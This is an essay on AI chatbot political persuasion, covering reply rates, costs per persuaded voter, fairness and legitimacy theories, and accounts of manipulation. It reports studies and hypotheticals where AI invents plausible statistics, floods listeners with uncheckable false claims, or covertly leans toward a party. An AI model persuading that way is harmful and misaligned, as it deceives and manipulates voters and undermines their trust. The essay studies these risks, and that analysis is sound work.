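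Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites CBS's report that only 1.7 per cent of the voters targeted by one campaign responded to its chatbots, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those who responded stayed engaged for an hour or more. At that rate, a campaign that texts 100,000 people would get 1,700 replies and between 170 and 340 long exchanges. Even if everyone who replied shifted by 10 points, the average shift among the 100,000 would be 0.17 points.

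Low reply rates could also create uneven effects if they differ between groups, and no laboratory experiment would detect this. If 3 per cent of young voters reply and 1 per cent of old voters do, young voters will shift three times as far on average, even if a conversation has the same effect on both groups.

### What a persuaded voter costs

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. In two experiments on the second step, with 10,417 people in total, chatbots persuaded about as well as campaign advertisements and other videos. In the first experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support for lower college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained after five weeks.

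To price the first step, they tried to recruit people for conversations. An advertisement on Meta's platforms cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations. A second one offered $1 for taking part and produced 102, at a total cost of about $264. The researchers also estimated the cost of recruiting through Prolific. They then divided the cost of reaching one person by the lasting effect:

cost per persuaded voter = cost per person reached ÷ lasting effect

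For example, $3.68 ÷ 0.05 is about $74.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement with payment | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

The chatbot's apparent cost advantage depends heavily on how much of the advertisement's survey effect would survive on YouTube, where people pay less attention than in a survey. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals to estimate this share, and the answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent, with a median of 14. The table uses 1 per cent. With the median estimate, the advertisement's lasting effect would be 0.7 points and a persuaded voter would cost about $7, far less than with any of the chatbots.

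The calculation also assumes that chatbots work as well in the field as in the survey. This is doubtful, since in the researchers' transcripts, people recruited through Prolific seemed to engage more readily than people recruited through Meta. If the true effect were half as large, the cost of persuading someone would double. Newer models are more persuasive, which would lower the cost. But the survey measured support for a policy, and the American election experiment found much smaller effects on the choice between candidates, so changing someone's vote would probably cost more.

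Chatbots are also hard to use on a large scale. Only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the paid Meta advertisement sent the chatbot at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimated that using the chatbot with Prolific's 110,000 active American users could persuade about 5,500 voters at most. They estimated that showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million adults could persuade 57,000. A month of YouTube advertising could persuade about 21,000, even by the lowest estimate.

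Recruitment costs can change which group a campaign would approach first. Suppose a conversation costs $2 in one group and persuades 4 per cent of people, while in another it costs $6 and persuades 8 per cent. A persuaded voter costs $50 in the first group and $75 in the second, so the campaign persuades more voters for the same money in the less susceptible group.

### Whether AI persuasion shows in election results

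Tadepalli argues on his blog that if AI persuaded people as well in the world as it does in experiments, the results should be visible by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, about 90 per cent of it on the Republican side. The polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas Republicans should have beaten their polls if the advertisements had produced a late swing. Foreign influence operations have also done poorly. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far operations spread, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts.

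His explanation is that experiments make persuasion easy. Participants have agreed to pay attention, receive long and well-informed messages, and tend to trust the chatbot. Outside experiments, people can ignore a text or scroll past a post. Kalla's experiment, published nine days after Tadepalli's post, and the low reply rate to campaign chatbots both support this explanation.

The argument from the polls is much weaker. Polls miss for many reasons, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. An AI-generated advertisement is also a one-way message, so its failure is little evidence about conversations. The effect of campaign chatbots would also be too small to detect this way. Suppose a campaign texts a million people in a state where three million vote, and 17,000 reply. If every 20 replies add one vote to the candidate's margin, the campaign gains 850 votes,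 or about 0.03 percentage points, which is less than a hundredth of the polling error.

The influence operations are a biased sample because OpenAI can report only those it finds. An operation that drew a large audience would probably be noticed, but one that persuaded people in private conversations might not be. Linch, a writer at the research organisation Forethought, argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026) that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. He counts building relationships and shaping what people pay attention to among these persuasive abilities, and neither polls nor single-chat experiments measure those two well.

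Experiments can still predict some real behaviour. In another version of their 2026 paper, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. But these donors, too, had agreed to talk beforehand. The evidence makes a large effect on the 2026 elections unlikely, mainly because so few people had persuasive conversations, but it does not rule out an effect big enough to decide a very close race.

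### What observation cannot show about cause

Surveys of chatbot users can't settle the dispute, because people choose whether to ask a chatbot about politics. If younger voters favour one party and also use chatbots more, users will favour that party even if no chatbot has changed anyone's mind. Following the same people over time doesn't solve the problem. Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote may be undecided, and undecided people are likely to change their answers before election day whether or not they ask.

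Campaign records have the same weakness, because the 1.7 per cent of voters who reply to a chatbot may be lonelier, angrier or more interested in politics than those who do not. Comparing the two groups would confuse the effect of the conversation with those differences.

A campaign could run a fair test by choosing at random whom to text and comparing everyone it texted with everyone it did not, but the people who never replied would dilute the effect. If an experiment needs 125 people to detect a 10-point effect when everyone in the persuasive group has the conversation, it would need about 430,000 when only 1.7 per cent do, because the average effect would fall to 0.17 points. To detect a difference in effect half that size between two equally large groups, such as men and women, it would need about seven million.

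Measuring the reply rate and the effect of a conversation separately would be far cheaper. The campaign would text everyone, record who replied, and randomly assign those people to a persuasive or a neutral conversation. If they all answered a survey afterwards, about 7,400 texts would produce the 125 people needed to detect the average effect, and about 118,000 would produce the 2,000 needed to detect a difference between two groups half as large as that effect. Multiplying each group's reply rate by the effect on those who replied would show whether the group that responds most strongly to a conversation also shifts most overall.

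## Whether unequal effects are unfair or weaken democratic legitimacy

Noels and colleagues list fairness and inclusion among the risks of persuasion by language models, but unequal effects are often harmless. A good anti-smoking campaign changes smokers' behaviour more than non-smokers', and this wrongs nobody. Even exact figures for how far chatbots shift each group would therefore not settle whether the differences are unfair. We need a further reason to call unequal political persuasion unfair, and philosophers of democracy have suggested several, most of them before chatbots existed.

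### The argument from unequal effects

A simple version of the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Citizens have a claim to equal standing in making collective decisions.
2. AI persuasion moves some groups of citizens further than others.
3. Moving some groups further than others makes citizens' standing unequal.
4. Therefore, AI persuasion wrongs some citizens.

Most democratic theorists accept the first premise if it means one person, one vote, but they disagree about whether it means anything more. In *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, Thomas Christiano (2022) argues that citizens should have equal shares of effective political power. He allows inequality only when it gives the less powerful more power than they would otherwise have. *Having Enough of a Say* defends a weaker requirement, that each citizen have enough of a say. One of its objections to equality is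 that a society where nobody can vote is as equal as one where everybody has one vote. If having enough of a say is all that matters, small differences in influence are not unjust.

In *Political Quality*, Estlund (2000) rejects equal influence as a goal. Making political decisions by coin toss would give everyone exactly the same influence, but few people would want that. He also notes that some people have more influence because they offer better reasons, and he knows of no democratic theorist who regrets this. If people may gain influence by offering better reasons, equal standing can't require every argument to have the same effect.

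The second premise is true, but researchers have found only small or inconsistent differences between parties, and the evidence on age, education and trust is weak. There is better evidence that some groups, such as younger adults, use chatbots more.

The third premise is the weakest. People who change their minds after a chat with an AI still have one vote each, and learning something relevant does not reduce their power. They may even gain influence, because parties compete hardest for voters they think they can persuade. Being outvoted because others changed their minds does not by itself wrong anyone.

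Christiano offers a better reason to object. He argues that political power depends partly on being able to understand and spread information. In his simplified example, employers learn about law and politics at work because their firms depend on it, and learn more from friends in the same position. Employees follow orders, learn little about politics from their jobs and went to worse schools. They are no less intelligent, but they have fewer ways to tell a sound message from one that merely grabs attention. They aren't to blame for this, since people often don't know what information they lack. If richer groups with opposing interests pay for messages that exploit this disadvantage, employees lose some of their power to pursue their own aims. The same objection doesn't apply to people who could easily have checked a message but didn't bother.

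Christiano calls his argument extremely speculative, and experiments with chatbots have given it little support so far. Political interest made no significant difference in the preregistered American test, and researchers have barely tested income or education. His argument also doesn't depend on one group's views shifting more than another's. For example, employees would have a complaint if misleading messages shifted their views by 2 points, even if accurate messages shifted employers' views by 5.

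### Equal effects, equal accuracy or equal power

If unequal effects are not unfair in themselves, judging fairness requires another standard. One possible standard is that chatbots should be equally accurate with every group, and another is that all sides should have equal power to persuade.

Equal effects are the wrong standard whenever one group has more to learn. Suppose that 60 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B believe a false claim about the effects of a tax cut, and that an accurate chatbot persuades a quarter of the mistaken people in each group to give it up. Belief in the claim falls by 15 percentage points in group A, to 45 per cent, and by 5 points in group B, to 15 per cent. The effect is three times as large in group A, although mistaken people in both groups were equally likely to change their minds. To reduce the effect in group A to 5 points, the chatbot would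 have to treat that group worse by leaving another 10 per cent of its members believing something false.

The equal-accuracy standard gives the right answer in this case, since the chatbot gave both groups the same evidence. But if the standard only compares groups, it is weak, because a chatbot that misleads everyone equally meets it. A chatbot can also be accurate but one-sided, telling people only the facts that support its case. And even if every chatbot treated all its users alike, groups that preferred different chatbots could receive information of different quality. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

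The third standard compares the persuaders instead of the listeners. It is met when each side can put its case with equally capable tools and equal resources. Sides with equal power in this sense need not have equal success, since the one with better arguments should win over more people. The standard is hard to apply because it depends on who counts as a side. Two large parties could have equal power while a small party or a local campaign had none.

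The table applies the three standards to four invented cases.

| Case | Equal effects | Equal accuracy | Equal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides have accurate chatbots, and the group with more false beliefs moves further | Violated | Met | Met |
| Both sides' chatbots lie to every group equally often, and all groups move equally | Met | Met | Met |
| Both sides' chatbots are less accurate with older people, but all groups move equally | Met | Violated | Met |
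| Only one side can afford a chatbot, which is accurate with everyone and moves all groups equally | Met | Met | Violated |

Equal effects do not work as a standard because they would rule out the chatbots that correct mistakes and allow the ones that mislead older people. The other two standards identify real problems, but the second case meets both, so they should also require a minimum level of accuracy. Unequal effects can still be a useful warning sign. If two groups start with the same beliefs and knowledge but change their views by very different amounts, it is worth checking whether the chatbot told them different things.

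Estlund's main argument is that making power equal by imposing limits can reduce discussion, and he thinks that more discussion generally leads to better decisions. Suppose one side can afford 100,000 conversations and the other 60,000. Limiting both to 60,000 makes them equal but reduces the total from 160,000 to 120,000. Estlund would accept some inequality to avoid that loss, though he condemns great inequality. His objection doesn't apply to paying for another 40,000 conversations for the poorer side, which would make the two sides equal without reducing discussion.

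### What different theories of legitimacy imply

A political decision is legitimate, roughly, if the state may rightly enforce it, and many philosophers think citizens then have a duty to obey it. A decision can be legitimate even if it is mistaken. Theories of democracy disagree about what makes decisions legitimate, so they also disagree about whether uneven persuasion matters.

#### Aggregative theories

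Aggregative theories treat democracy as a fair way to combine what people want. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* describes Douglas Rae's argument that if people are equally likely to prefer either of two options, majority rule gives each person the best chance of getting what they prefer.

This argument takes voters' preferences as given, so uneven persuasion does not matter as long as everyone can vote and officials count the votes equally. This is also its weakness, because if a company could give most voters the preferences it wanted them to have, the company would choose the outcome even though majority rule would still satisfy those preferences.

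#### Equality-based theories

Other theories value majority rule because it treats people as equals. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano says that a democratic assembly realises public equality by giving each person an equal say, which lets people see that they are being treated as equals. The encyclopedia also describes Niko Kolodny's view that equal political power prevents a kind of hierarchy in relationships between people. On his account, political decisions direct the use of force, and those with more power over that force have a higher social status than everyone else.

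By this reasoning, the worry is about a person or company that can influence millions of votes when nobody has comparable influence over it. Responding more strongly to arguments does not make a group inferior to anyone. Hidden influence is especially troubling for Christiano's version, because people can't tell whether they are being treated as equals if they don't know who is shaping political arguments.

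#### Deliberative theories

The philosopher Fabienne Peter points out that political equality means something different in deliberative theories, where it has to ensure that people can take part in discussion as equals. *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus* (2006) quotes Joshua Cohen's classic statement that outcomes are legitimate only if they could be the object of "free and reasoned agreement among equals". Cohen was describing an ideal, and Crooked Timber's *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009) quotes him as saying that his model and Jürgen Habermas's both assume away inequalities of power.

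Deliberative theorists want arguments to change minds, so they have no reason to object if some groups change theirs more. They care about how the discussion works. Habermas (2006), in *Political Communication in Media Society*, says it should be public and transparent, everyone should have an equal opportunity to take part, and there should be good reason to expect reasonable outcomes. He cites an experiment in which people gave their opinions five weeks before and five weeks after discussing the issues in groups. They became better informed, and their opinions shifted in one direction instead of polarising.

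A campaign chatbot falls short of this model in two ways. Its conversations are private, so opponents can't answer claims they never see. They are also one-sided. The voter can reply, but the chatbot will keep arguing for its candidate however good the objection is, and the campaign may use the objection only to make the next conversation more persuasive.

Habermas does not require every exchange to meet his standard, however. Newspapers and broadcasters also speak to audiences who can't answer back. He thinks mass communication can still support legitimate decisions if the media are independent of political and economic power, and if ordinary citizens and the people who dominate public debate respond to each other. One-sided chatbots could therefore be acceptable in a healthy system. In a later essay, Habermas doubts that digital media provide such a system, because social media users increasingly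 talk in closed and fragmented groups. Private chatbot conversations could divide public discussion further.

#### Epistemic theories

According to epistemic theories, democracy is valuable partly because it tends to reach correct decisions. In Estlund's version, democratic decisions have authority because the procedure does better than random choice, and better than any other system that all reasonable citizens could accept. Uneven persuasion can therefore increase legitimacy. If one group holds more false beliefs, correcting them should improve the electorate's decisions, and this requires changing that group's beliefs the most.

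But a chatbot can also make an electorate less reliable, even if it is no more often wrong than the voters it persuades. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, explains why. If each voter is more likely than not to choose the better of two options, and voters make their mistakes independently, a majority of a large electorate is very likely to be right. With 10,001 voters who are each right 51 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 97.7 per cent of the time. (The encyclopedia gives 99.97 per cent for almost the same example, which is too high.)

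Suppose that 300 of these voters all follow the same chatbot, which is also right 51 per cent of the time. The majority's chance of being right falls to about 58 per cent, because when the chatbot is wrong, all 300 votes are wrong. The chatbot would have to be right about 97 per cent of the time to keep the majority as reliable as before. These figures are the same whether the 300 voters belong to one group or are spread across the population.

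Real voters already follow parties, newspapers and friends, so their mistakes are far from independent and a chatbot would do less damage than in this example. It could even help by giving people information their usual sources leave out. Still, the calculation shows why an epistemic theorist might worry more about many people relying on the same chatbot than about one group responding more strongly.

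More discussion also does not guarantee better decisions, although Estlund's argument requires it to. Hackenburg and colleagues compared different kinds of human and AI persuaders and found that the number of claims in a conversation explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

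### An election that persuasion reverses

Suppose that 10 million people vote and that, before a chatbot campaign, one candidate leads by 5.05 million votes to 4.95 million. One group makes up 30 per cent of voters, or 3 million people. If 2 per cent of that group, or 60,000 people, switch from the leader to the rival, the rival wins by 5.01 million votes to 4.99 million.

If the chatbot had persuaded 0.6 per cent of voters in every group to switch, the total would still have been 60,000 and the result would have been the same. Anyone who objects to the chatbot changing the result must therefore be objecting to something other than its unequal effects.

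Getting 2 per cent of a group to switch would be difficult. In the Canadian and Polish election experiments, about one participant in ten changed their vote. At that rate, a fifth of the group would have to talk with the rival's chatbot, and none with the leader's. Chatbots persuaded American voters much less, and few Americans ask chatbots about elections. But a closer race would require fewer conversations, so the case is not far-fetched.

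If the chatbot's arguments were true and relevant, and the leading candidate had an equal chance to answer them, it is hard to object to the reversal. The 60,000 voters learned something and voted accordingly. On an epistemic account, the election probably reached a better decision. A deliberative theorist might still want the arguments to have been public, but would not want voters to ignore them. Throwing out the result because one group moved more would give less weight to that group's considered votes.

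True arguments can still mislead people by leaving things out. A chatbot might correctly tell people that a candidate's health plan would raise their taxes by £300 a year, but not that it would cut their insurance costs by £500. If the 60,000 people would not have switched after hearing the best true arguments from both sides, the rival won because those voters heard only part of the case.

AI's persuasive effect may also fade before the winner's term ends. Hackenburg and colleagues found that only about 14 per cent of AI's effect on policy opinions remained after five to ten months. If voting preferences faded at the same rate, fewer than 9,000 of the 60,000 would still prefer the rival the following year. Most voters would then want the original leader, but the rival might govern for several more years. This is hard to dismiss on an aggregative theory, because the government would be carrying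 out a preference that the majority held only briefly. But other campaigning raises the same problem, and the human persuaders' effects faded at least as much.

### Three replies

One reply to these worries is that political persuasion has always been uneven. Campaigns have long concentrated on particular districts, and newspapers have served particular classes. *On Democratic Equality*, which is not about AI, describes how dominant groups shape other people's views and preferences through education, culture and the mass media. Uneven effects are therefore not a new kind of wrong, but some of the older inequalities may have been unjust too. AI could also make them worse, since it outperforms the professional persuaders that wealthy organisations already hire.

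Equally persuasive chatbots on opposing sides could also cancel each other out, but only if they reach equally many people. In the Canadian and Polish experiments, the two sides' chatbots were about equally persuasive, but outside an experiment one side's may reach more people. If each chatbot moves the people it reaches by 5 points, but one reaches 30 per cent of a group and the other 10 per cent, the group still shifts by 1 point. And if both sides persuade people with falsehoods, voters will be worse informed even if the balance of votes doesn't change.

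The most hopeful reply is that AI will inform people, a possibility Hackenburg and colleagues take seriously because AI persuades mainly by supplying a lot of information. They also suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots campaigners compete with richer rivals. Whether citizens gain depends on what the chatbot replaces. Ordinary political advertising is often selective or misleading, so an imperfect chatbot could be an improvement. But a fast stream of claims could leave people unable to tell which ones matter.

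### Influence for those who own the models

None of these replies addresses the power of the companies that build the models. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways AI persuasion could concentrate influence. Access could be unequal, with rich corporations, campaigns and governments getting the most from the best systems. Influence could also become concentrated even if everyone had the same access, because suppliers can decide which positions their models will argue for.

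Suppose two parties each pay the same company for a million conversations. If the model persuades 2 per cent of listeners for one party and 1.5 per cent for the other, the first party gains 5,000 more converts. If the company caused that difference by making the model argue less well for one side, it influenced the election without running a campaign. Comparing effects across age groups, classes and regions might not reveal the problem, because every group could have moved by the same amount.

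This is a stronger complaint than the argument from unequal effects because it identifies someone with more power than other citizens. On Kolodny's view, such power could create the kind of hierarchy that democracy is supposed to prevent. *Political Philosophy of Data and AI* (2022) objects that corporations with great power over technology have no democratic authorisation. *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (Benn and Lazar, 2021) argues that objections to AI-driven influence are more convincing when they concern the structure of society than when they concern one party's treatment of another. A system in which a few companies supply most of the political arguments could be objectionable even if no single chat wrongs anyone.

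How much power AI companies have over public opinion is uncertain. Models without instructions to persuade had no detectable effect on Americans' policy opinions. Campaigns can also choose between competing suppliers or run open models, and they still have to find people willing to talk to the models. These limits make it harder for one company to control public opinion, but they do not rule out influence over a close election.

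Competition can restrain a company only if its customers notice what it is doing. A party whose chatbot persuades fewer people may not know whether the supplier has weakened the model or the party's own case is weaker. To find out, it could have several companies' models argue for both sides and compare the results. If only one company's model did unusually badly for that party, the model would probably be the cause.

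## When persuading a susceptible group is manipulation

People can have a complaint against a persuader even if everyone has an equal vote and both sides have equal resources. Suppose a campaign discovers that lonely people rarely question what a friendly chatbot tells them, and targets them with one for that reason. Many people would call this manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what makes it so.

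Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) treats which influences are manipulative and when manipulation is wrong as separate questions. Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. For example, an interrogator might be right to manipulate a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives people reasons they can assess, and with coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. Three accounts of what distinguishes manipulation are especially relevant to chatbots.

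### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as a hidden influence on someone's decisions. If we know someone is trying to influence us, we can take that into account, and the decision is still our own. In one of their examples, you love martinis but shouldn't drink, and your friends parade martinis in front of you. This is temptation but not manipulation, because you can see what they are doing. In another version, your friends know you worry about your weight, so they secretly arrange for you to see articles about the calories in alcohol. This is manipulation, even if every article is accurate and you agree that you should drink less.

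Strictly, influence only has to be hidden to count as manipulation, though Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum think that closer targeting makes it more worrying. Their paper *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) defines online manipulation more narrowly, as hidden influence that also targets and exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions.

It is unclear what has to be hidden for persuasion to count as manipulation. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) lists the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism and the way the message was produced as possibilities. If hiding how a message was produced were enough, every undeclared AI message would be manipulative, including the accurate ones in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, who did not tell participants whether they were talking with a person or an AI.

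Susser and colleagues count influence as hidden only if people lack a roughly correct idea of why a message is there and how it works. Smokers understand the purpose of a graphic warning on a cigarette packet, even if they don't know the psychology behind it. But the influence would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid officials to introduce the warnings, hoping that smokers would drink instead.

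The main objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence is that guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure seem manipulative even though everyone can see them. Susser and colleagues reply that people who give in to open pressure have either been coerced or acted for bad reasons. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, also objects that under this definition, a scheme stops being manipulation if its victim happens to see through it. He worries that governments would then teach the public to spot manipulation instead of restraining the manipulators.

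### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

In 1996 Noggle proposed that manipulators try to make a person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. In his account, beliefs should be true, desires should be for things we have reason to want, emotions should suit the situation, and we should pay most attention to whatever matters most to the choice. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unfounded suspicions. In a 2025 book, Noggle extended the account to pressure, which he thinks works by getting people to act against their better judgement.

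On this account, unlike the hidden-influence account, the friends who secretly share accurate articles are not manipulating you if the articles give you true beliefs and draw your attention to something important, because nothing has fallen short of an ideal. Noggle (2021) begins *Manipulation in Politics* by describing manipulation as a way of getting people to do what they were not initially inclined to do, but good arguments can do that too.

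Philosophers also disagree about whose standards determine what counts as a fault. On Noggle's original account, manipulators must be trying to cause what they themselves regard as a fault, so a canvasser who sincerely repeats a false rumour is mistaken but not manipulative. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, under which the canvasser's sincerity would not rule out manipulation.

### Indifference to reasons

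The philosopher Moti Gorin describes a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks this is the best way to win. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) considers her manipulative because she would have used any tactic that worked better.

On Klenk's definition, a persuader acts manipulatively if two things are true:

1. The persuader uses some method to get a person to do, think or feel something.
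2. The persuader disregards whether the method reveals any reasons for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Persuasion is manipulation when the persuader would have chosen the same method even if it revealed no reasons to the audience. Klenk first called this disregard for reasons "carelessness" but changed the term to "indifference" because manipulators often plan carefully.

One objection to Klenk's account is that much ordinary selling would count as manipulation. Klenk accepts this because he does not think manipulation is always wrong. For example, parents often influence small children without trying to show them reasons. If manipulation is this common and often harmless, calling a campaign manipulative does not settle whether it was wrong.

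### Systems without clear intentions

A chatbot may have no intentions, or none that anyone can identify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm that tests versions of a digital platform and keeps whichever gets more people to vote for a particular candidate. The algorithm could end up using tactics that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them.

Susser and colleagues think manipulation requires someone to intend the influence to be hidden. They also define manipulative practices as strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation, so we can criticise the campaign or company behind a chatbot without settling what the chatbot intends. Under Noggle's original account, we also have to consider the people behind the chatbot, unless the model has its own view of which beliefs are faulty. An objective standard avoids this difficulty,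 because we can check whether a claim is false without knowing what, if anything, the model believes.

Klenk's account is the easiest to apply to AI systems, because its later version defines manipulation by a system's function instead of by anyone's intention. On that version, a video site's recommendations are manipulative if they exist to keep people watching and nothing in the system favours videos that give people good reasons to watch.

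In 2021 Klenk doubted that machines could aim to reveal reasons, since most could not understand cause and effect. Today's chatbots are much better at explaining reasons, but his account also depends on why they give them. Hackenburg and colleagues told their chatbots to rely on information because earlier research had found that this was the best way to change attitudes. To encourage charity donations, they switched to facts about what a donation achieves, because research had found that such facts were more effective at changing behaviour. They were trying to measure persuasion, but a campaign that chose its instructions only by what worked would resemble Gorin's politician.

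Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than we normally apply to people. One reason is that a careless chatbot could mislead millions of voters, far more than the few dozen a careless canvasser might.

### Being persuadable and being vulnerable

It is good to change one's mind in response to a good argument, but being easy to persuade is a weakness if bad arguments work just as well. Suppose a sound argument moves group A by 12 points and an unsound one moves it by 2, while each moves group B by 7. An experiment that used both arguments equally often would find the same average effect in the two groups, although only group B is vulnerable. An experiment that used only the sound argument would make group A seem to be the group that needs protection.

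The main political experiments have not compared how groups respond to sound and unsound arguments, so their subgroup effects can't distinguish openness to good arguments from vulnerability to manipulation. A better test would give each group both kinds of argument for the same position and measure how much more the sound ones changed people's views.

Some vulnerabilities are common to all people, while others depend on circumstances. Susser and colleagues divide the circumstantial ones into structural vulnerabilities, which come from conditions such as poverty or discrimination, and individual ones, which come from a person's history, personality or habits. The two can reinforce each other. For example, companies and governments may hold more data on a group they watch more closely, which makes it easier to find each member's vulnerabilities.

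A vulnerability can also be temporary. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about detecting when teenagers as young as 14 felt anxious, useless or like a failure. Facebook called the report misleading and said the research was not for targeting advertisements. Susser and colleagues have no doubt that targeting teenagers with advertisements at such moments would be manipulative. An experiment that measured teenagers' average response on an ordinary day could miss this vulnerability.

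Loneliness and dependence are harder to study because they involve a relationship. Klenk (2025), in *Ethics of Generative AI*, opens with a woman in a café talking to an AI companion, an old friend that never interrupts and that reassured her when she lost her job. If the companion favoured a candidate, she might agree because she trusts it or fears disappointing it, and she might have nobody else to ask. Participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had no existing relationship with their conversation partners, and the researchers note that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective. Such experiments therefore provide little evidence about people who depend on a chatbot.

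### Four cases

The table gives each account's verdict on four ways of using AI to persuade.

| Case | Hidden influence | Faulty beliefs, desires or emotions | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate arguments sent to everyone | Not manipulative if the sender and purpose are clear | Not manipulative unless omissions mislead people | Manipulative if the sender would have used anything that worked |
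| Accurate arguments sent only to those most likely to yield | Manipulative if people could not reasonably guess why they were chosen | Not manipulative unless omissions mislead people | Manipulative if the sender cared only about who would yield |
| A flood of claims, some false, that listeners cannot sort | Manipulative if the sender meant to hide the falsehoods; a manipulative practice if the sender should have expected them | Manipulative if the sender meant to mislead; on an objective standard, sincerity is no defence | Manipulative if the sender did not care whether the claims gave people real reasons |
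| A trusted assistant that leans without saying so | Manipulative if someone meant the lean to go unnoticed | Manipulative if someone meant to distort beliefs or attention; on an objective standard, the distortion matters more than the motive | Manipulative if the lean serves a goal other than giving people reasons |

#### Accurate arguments for everyone

Even very uneven effects here would not change whether the persuasion counts as manipulation on any of these accounts. If one group changes its views twice as much as another because it had heard fewer of the facts, the sender has still not hidden anything from that group or misled it. The persuasion could still count as manipulation on the indifference account, but that judgment depends on the sender's motive and would be the same if every group changed its views equally.

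#### Accurate arguments for those most likely to yield

Sending the same accurate arguments only to selected people resembles the friends' secret plan to share articles. But voters generally know that parties concentrate on the undecided, so a party that sends leaflets to a closely contested district hides little. Voters are less likely to guess that a campaign chose them because software analysed their private conversations. Susser and colleagues call Cambridge Analytica's targeting manipulative for a similar reason, even though nobody knows how well it worked.

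Why people are likely to be persuaded also matters. They may not have heard the arguments, so the campaign is informing those with most to learn. Or they may be isolated and have nobody to discuss the arguments with. A prediction model that gives each person only a score does not distinguish between these two reasons, so a campaign that relies on the score alone may exploit isolated people without knowing it.

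#### A flood of claims, some false

In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Checking each claim for one minute would take 37 minutes, but the median persuasive conversation lasted only 14. Listeners' suspicions did not help them much either, since the correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and their sense of being lied to was only 0.05. Differences in accuracy therefore explain only about 0.25 per cent of the variation in suspicion.

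That doesn't prove nobody can spot a false claim. People's ratings of their partners are noisy, which weakens correlations, and listeners may have noticed an error without thinking it was a lie. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that long, rapid messages may leave less time for critical thought. If so, AI's effects should have faded faster than those of human persuaders, but they did not. The evidence that people can't tell true claims from false ones is therefore stronger than the evidence that long, rapid messages keep them from thinking critically.

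A campaign that doesn't intend its chatbot's falsehoods isn't manipulating anyone on the strict version of the hidden-influence account. But now that these results are published, a reasonable campaign should expect an unchecked chatbot to mislead people without their noticing. Deliberate falsehoods are a clearer case. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment by Timm and colleagues in which AI agents followed instructions to invent plausible statistics. In personalised debates, these agents changed people's positions significantly more often than ordinary human arguments did. A campaign that used this tactic would be manipulative on all three accounts.

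#### A trusted assistant that leans

People usually ask an assistant for help, so they have less reason to be on guard than when they talk with a campaign's chatbot. Susser and colleagues make a similar point about advertisements designed to look like news, which readers take for information unless they are especially vigilant.

The source of the lean matters most on the hidden-influence account. If a company secretly instructs its assistant to favour one party and this changes someone's decision, that is clearly manipulation. If the lean is an unnoticed accident of training, nobody has intended to hide it. A company that discovers the lean and says nothing is harder to excuse, because it knows that users are relying on a false assumption.

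It is uncertain how much such a lean changes opinions. Noels and colleagues cite an experiment by Potter and colleagues in which nearly 20 per cent of Trump supporters reduced their support for him after talking with AI, but some might have done so anyway. The experiment also could not measure the effect of an assistant that someone has trusted for years.

### Whether it is insulting to call people susceptible

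Concern about susceptible groups can become contempt for them. The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue that many sales and marketing practices manipulate consumers. Sarah Skwire replied, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that their approach shows "contempt for the decisions made by people who are poorer" and of a lower social class than they are. Noggle takes this as a warning against assuming that people who choose differently from us must be victims of manipulation. In politics, we could easily assume that a chatbot had manipulated voters whenever it moved them towards the party we oppose.

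The best protection against this mistake is to judge the persuader's methods and arguments without considering who changed their mind or which side gained. Labels for whole groups also tend to go beyond the evidence. In the Polish election experiment, older voters moved less than younger ones, although many people might assume that older voters are easy to manipulate. Being unable to check 37 claims in 14 minutes is also hardly a weakness specific to one group.

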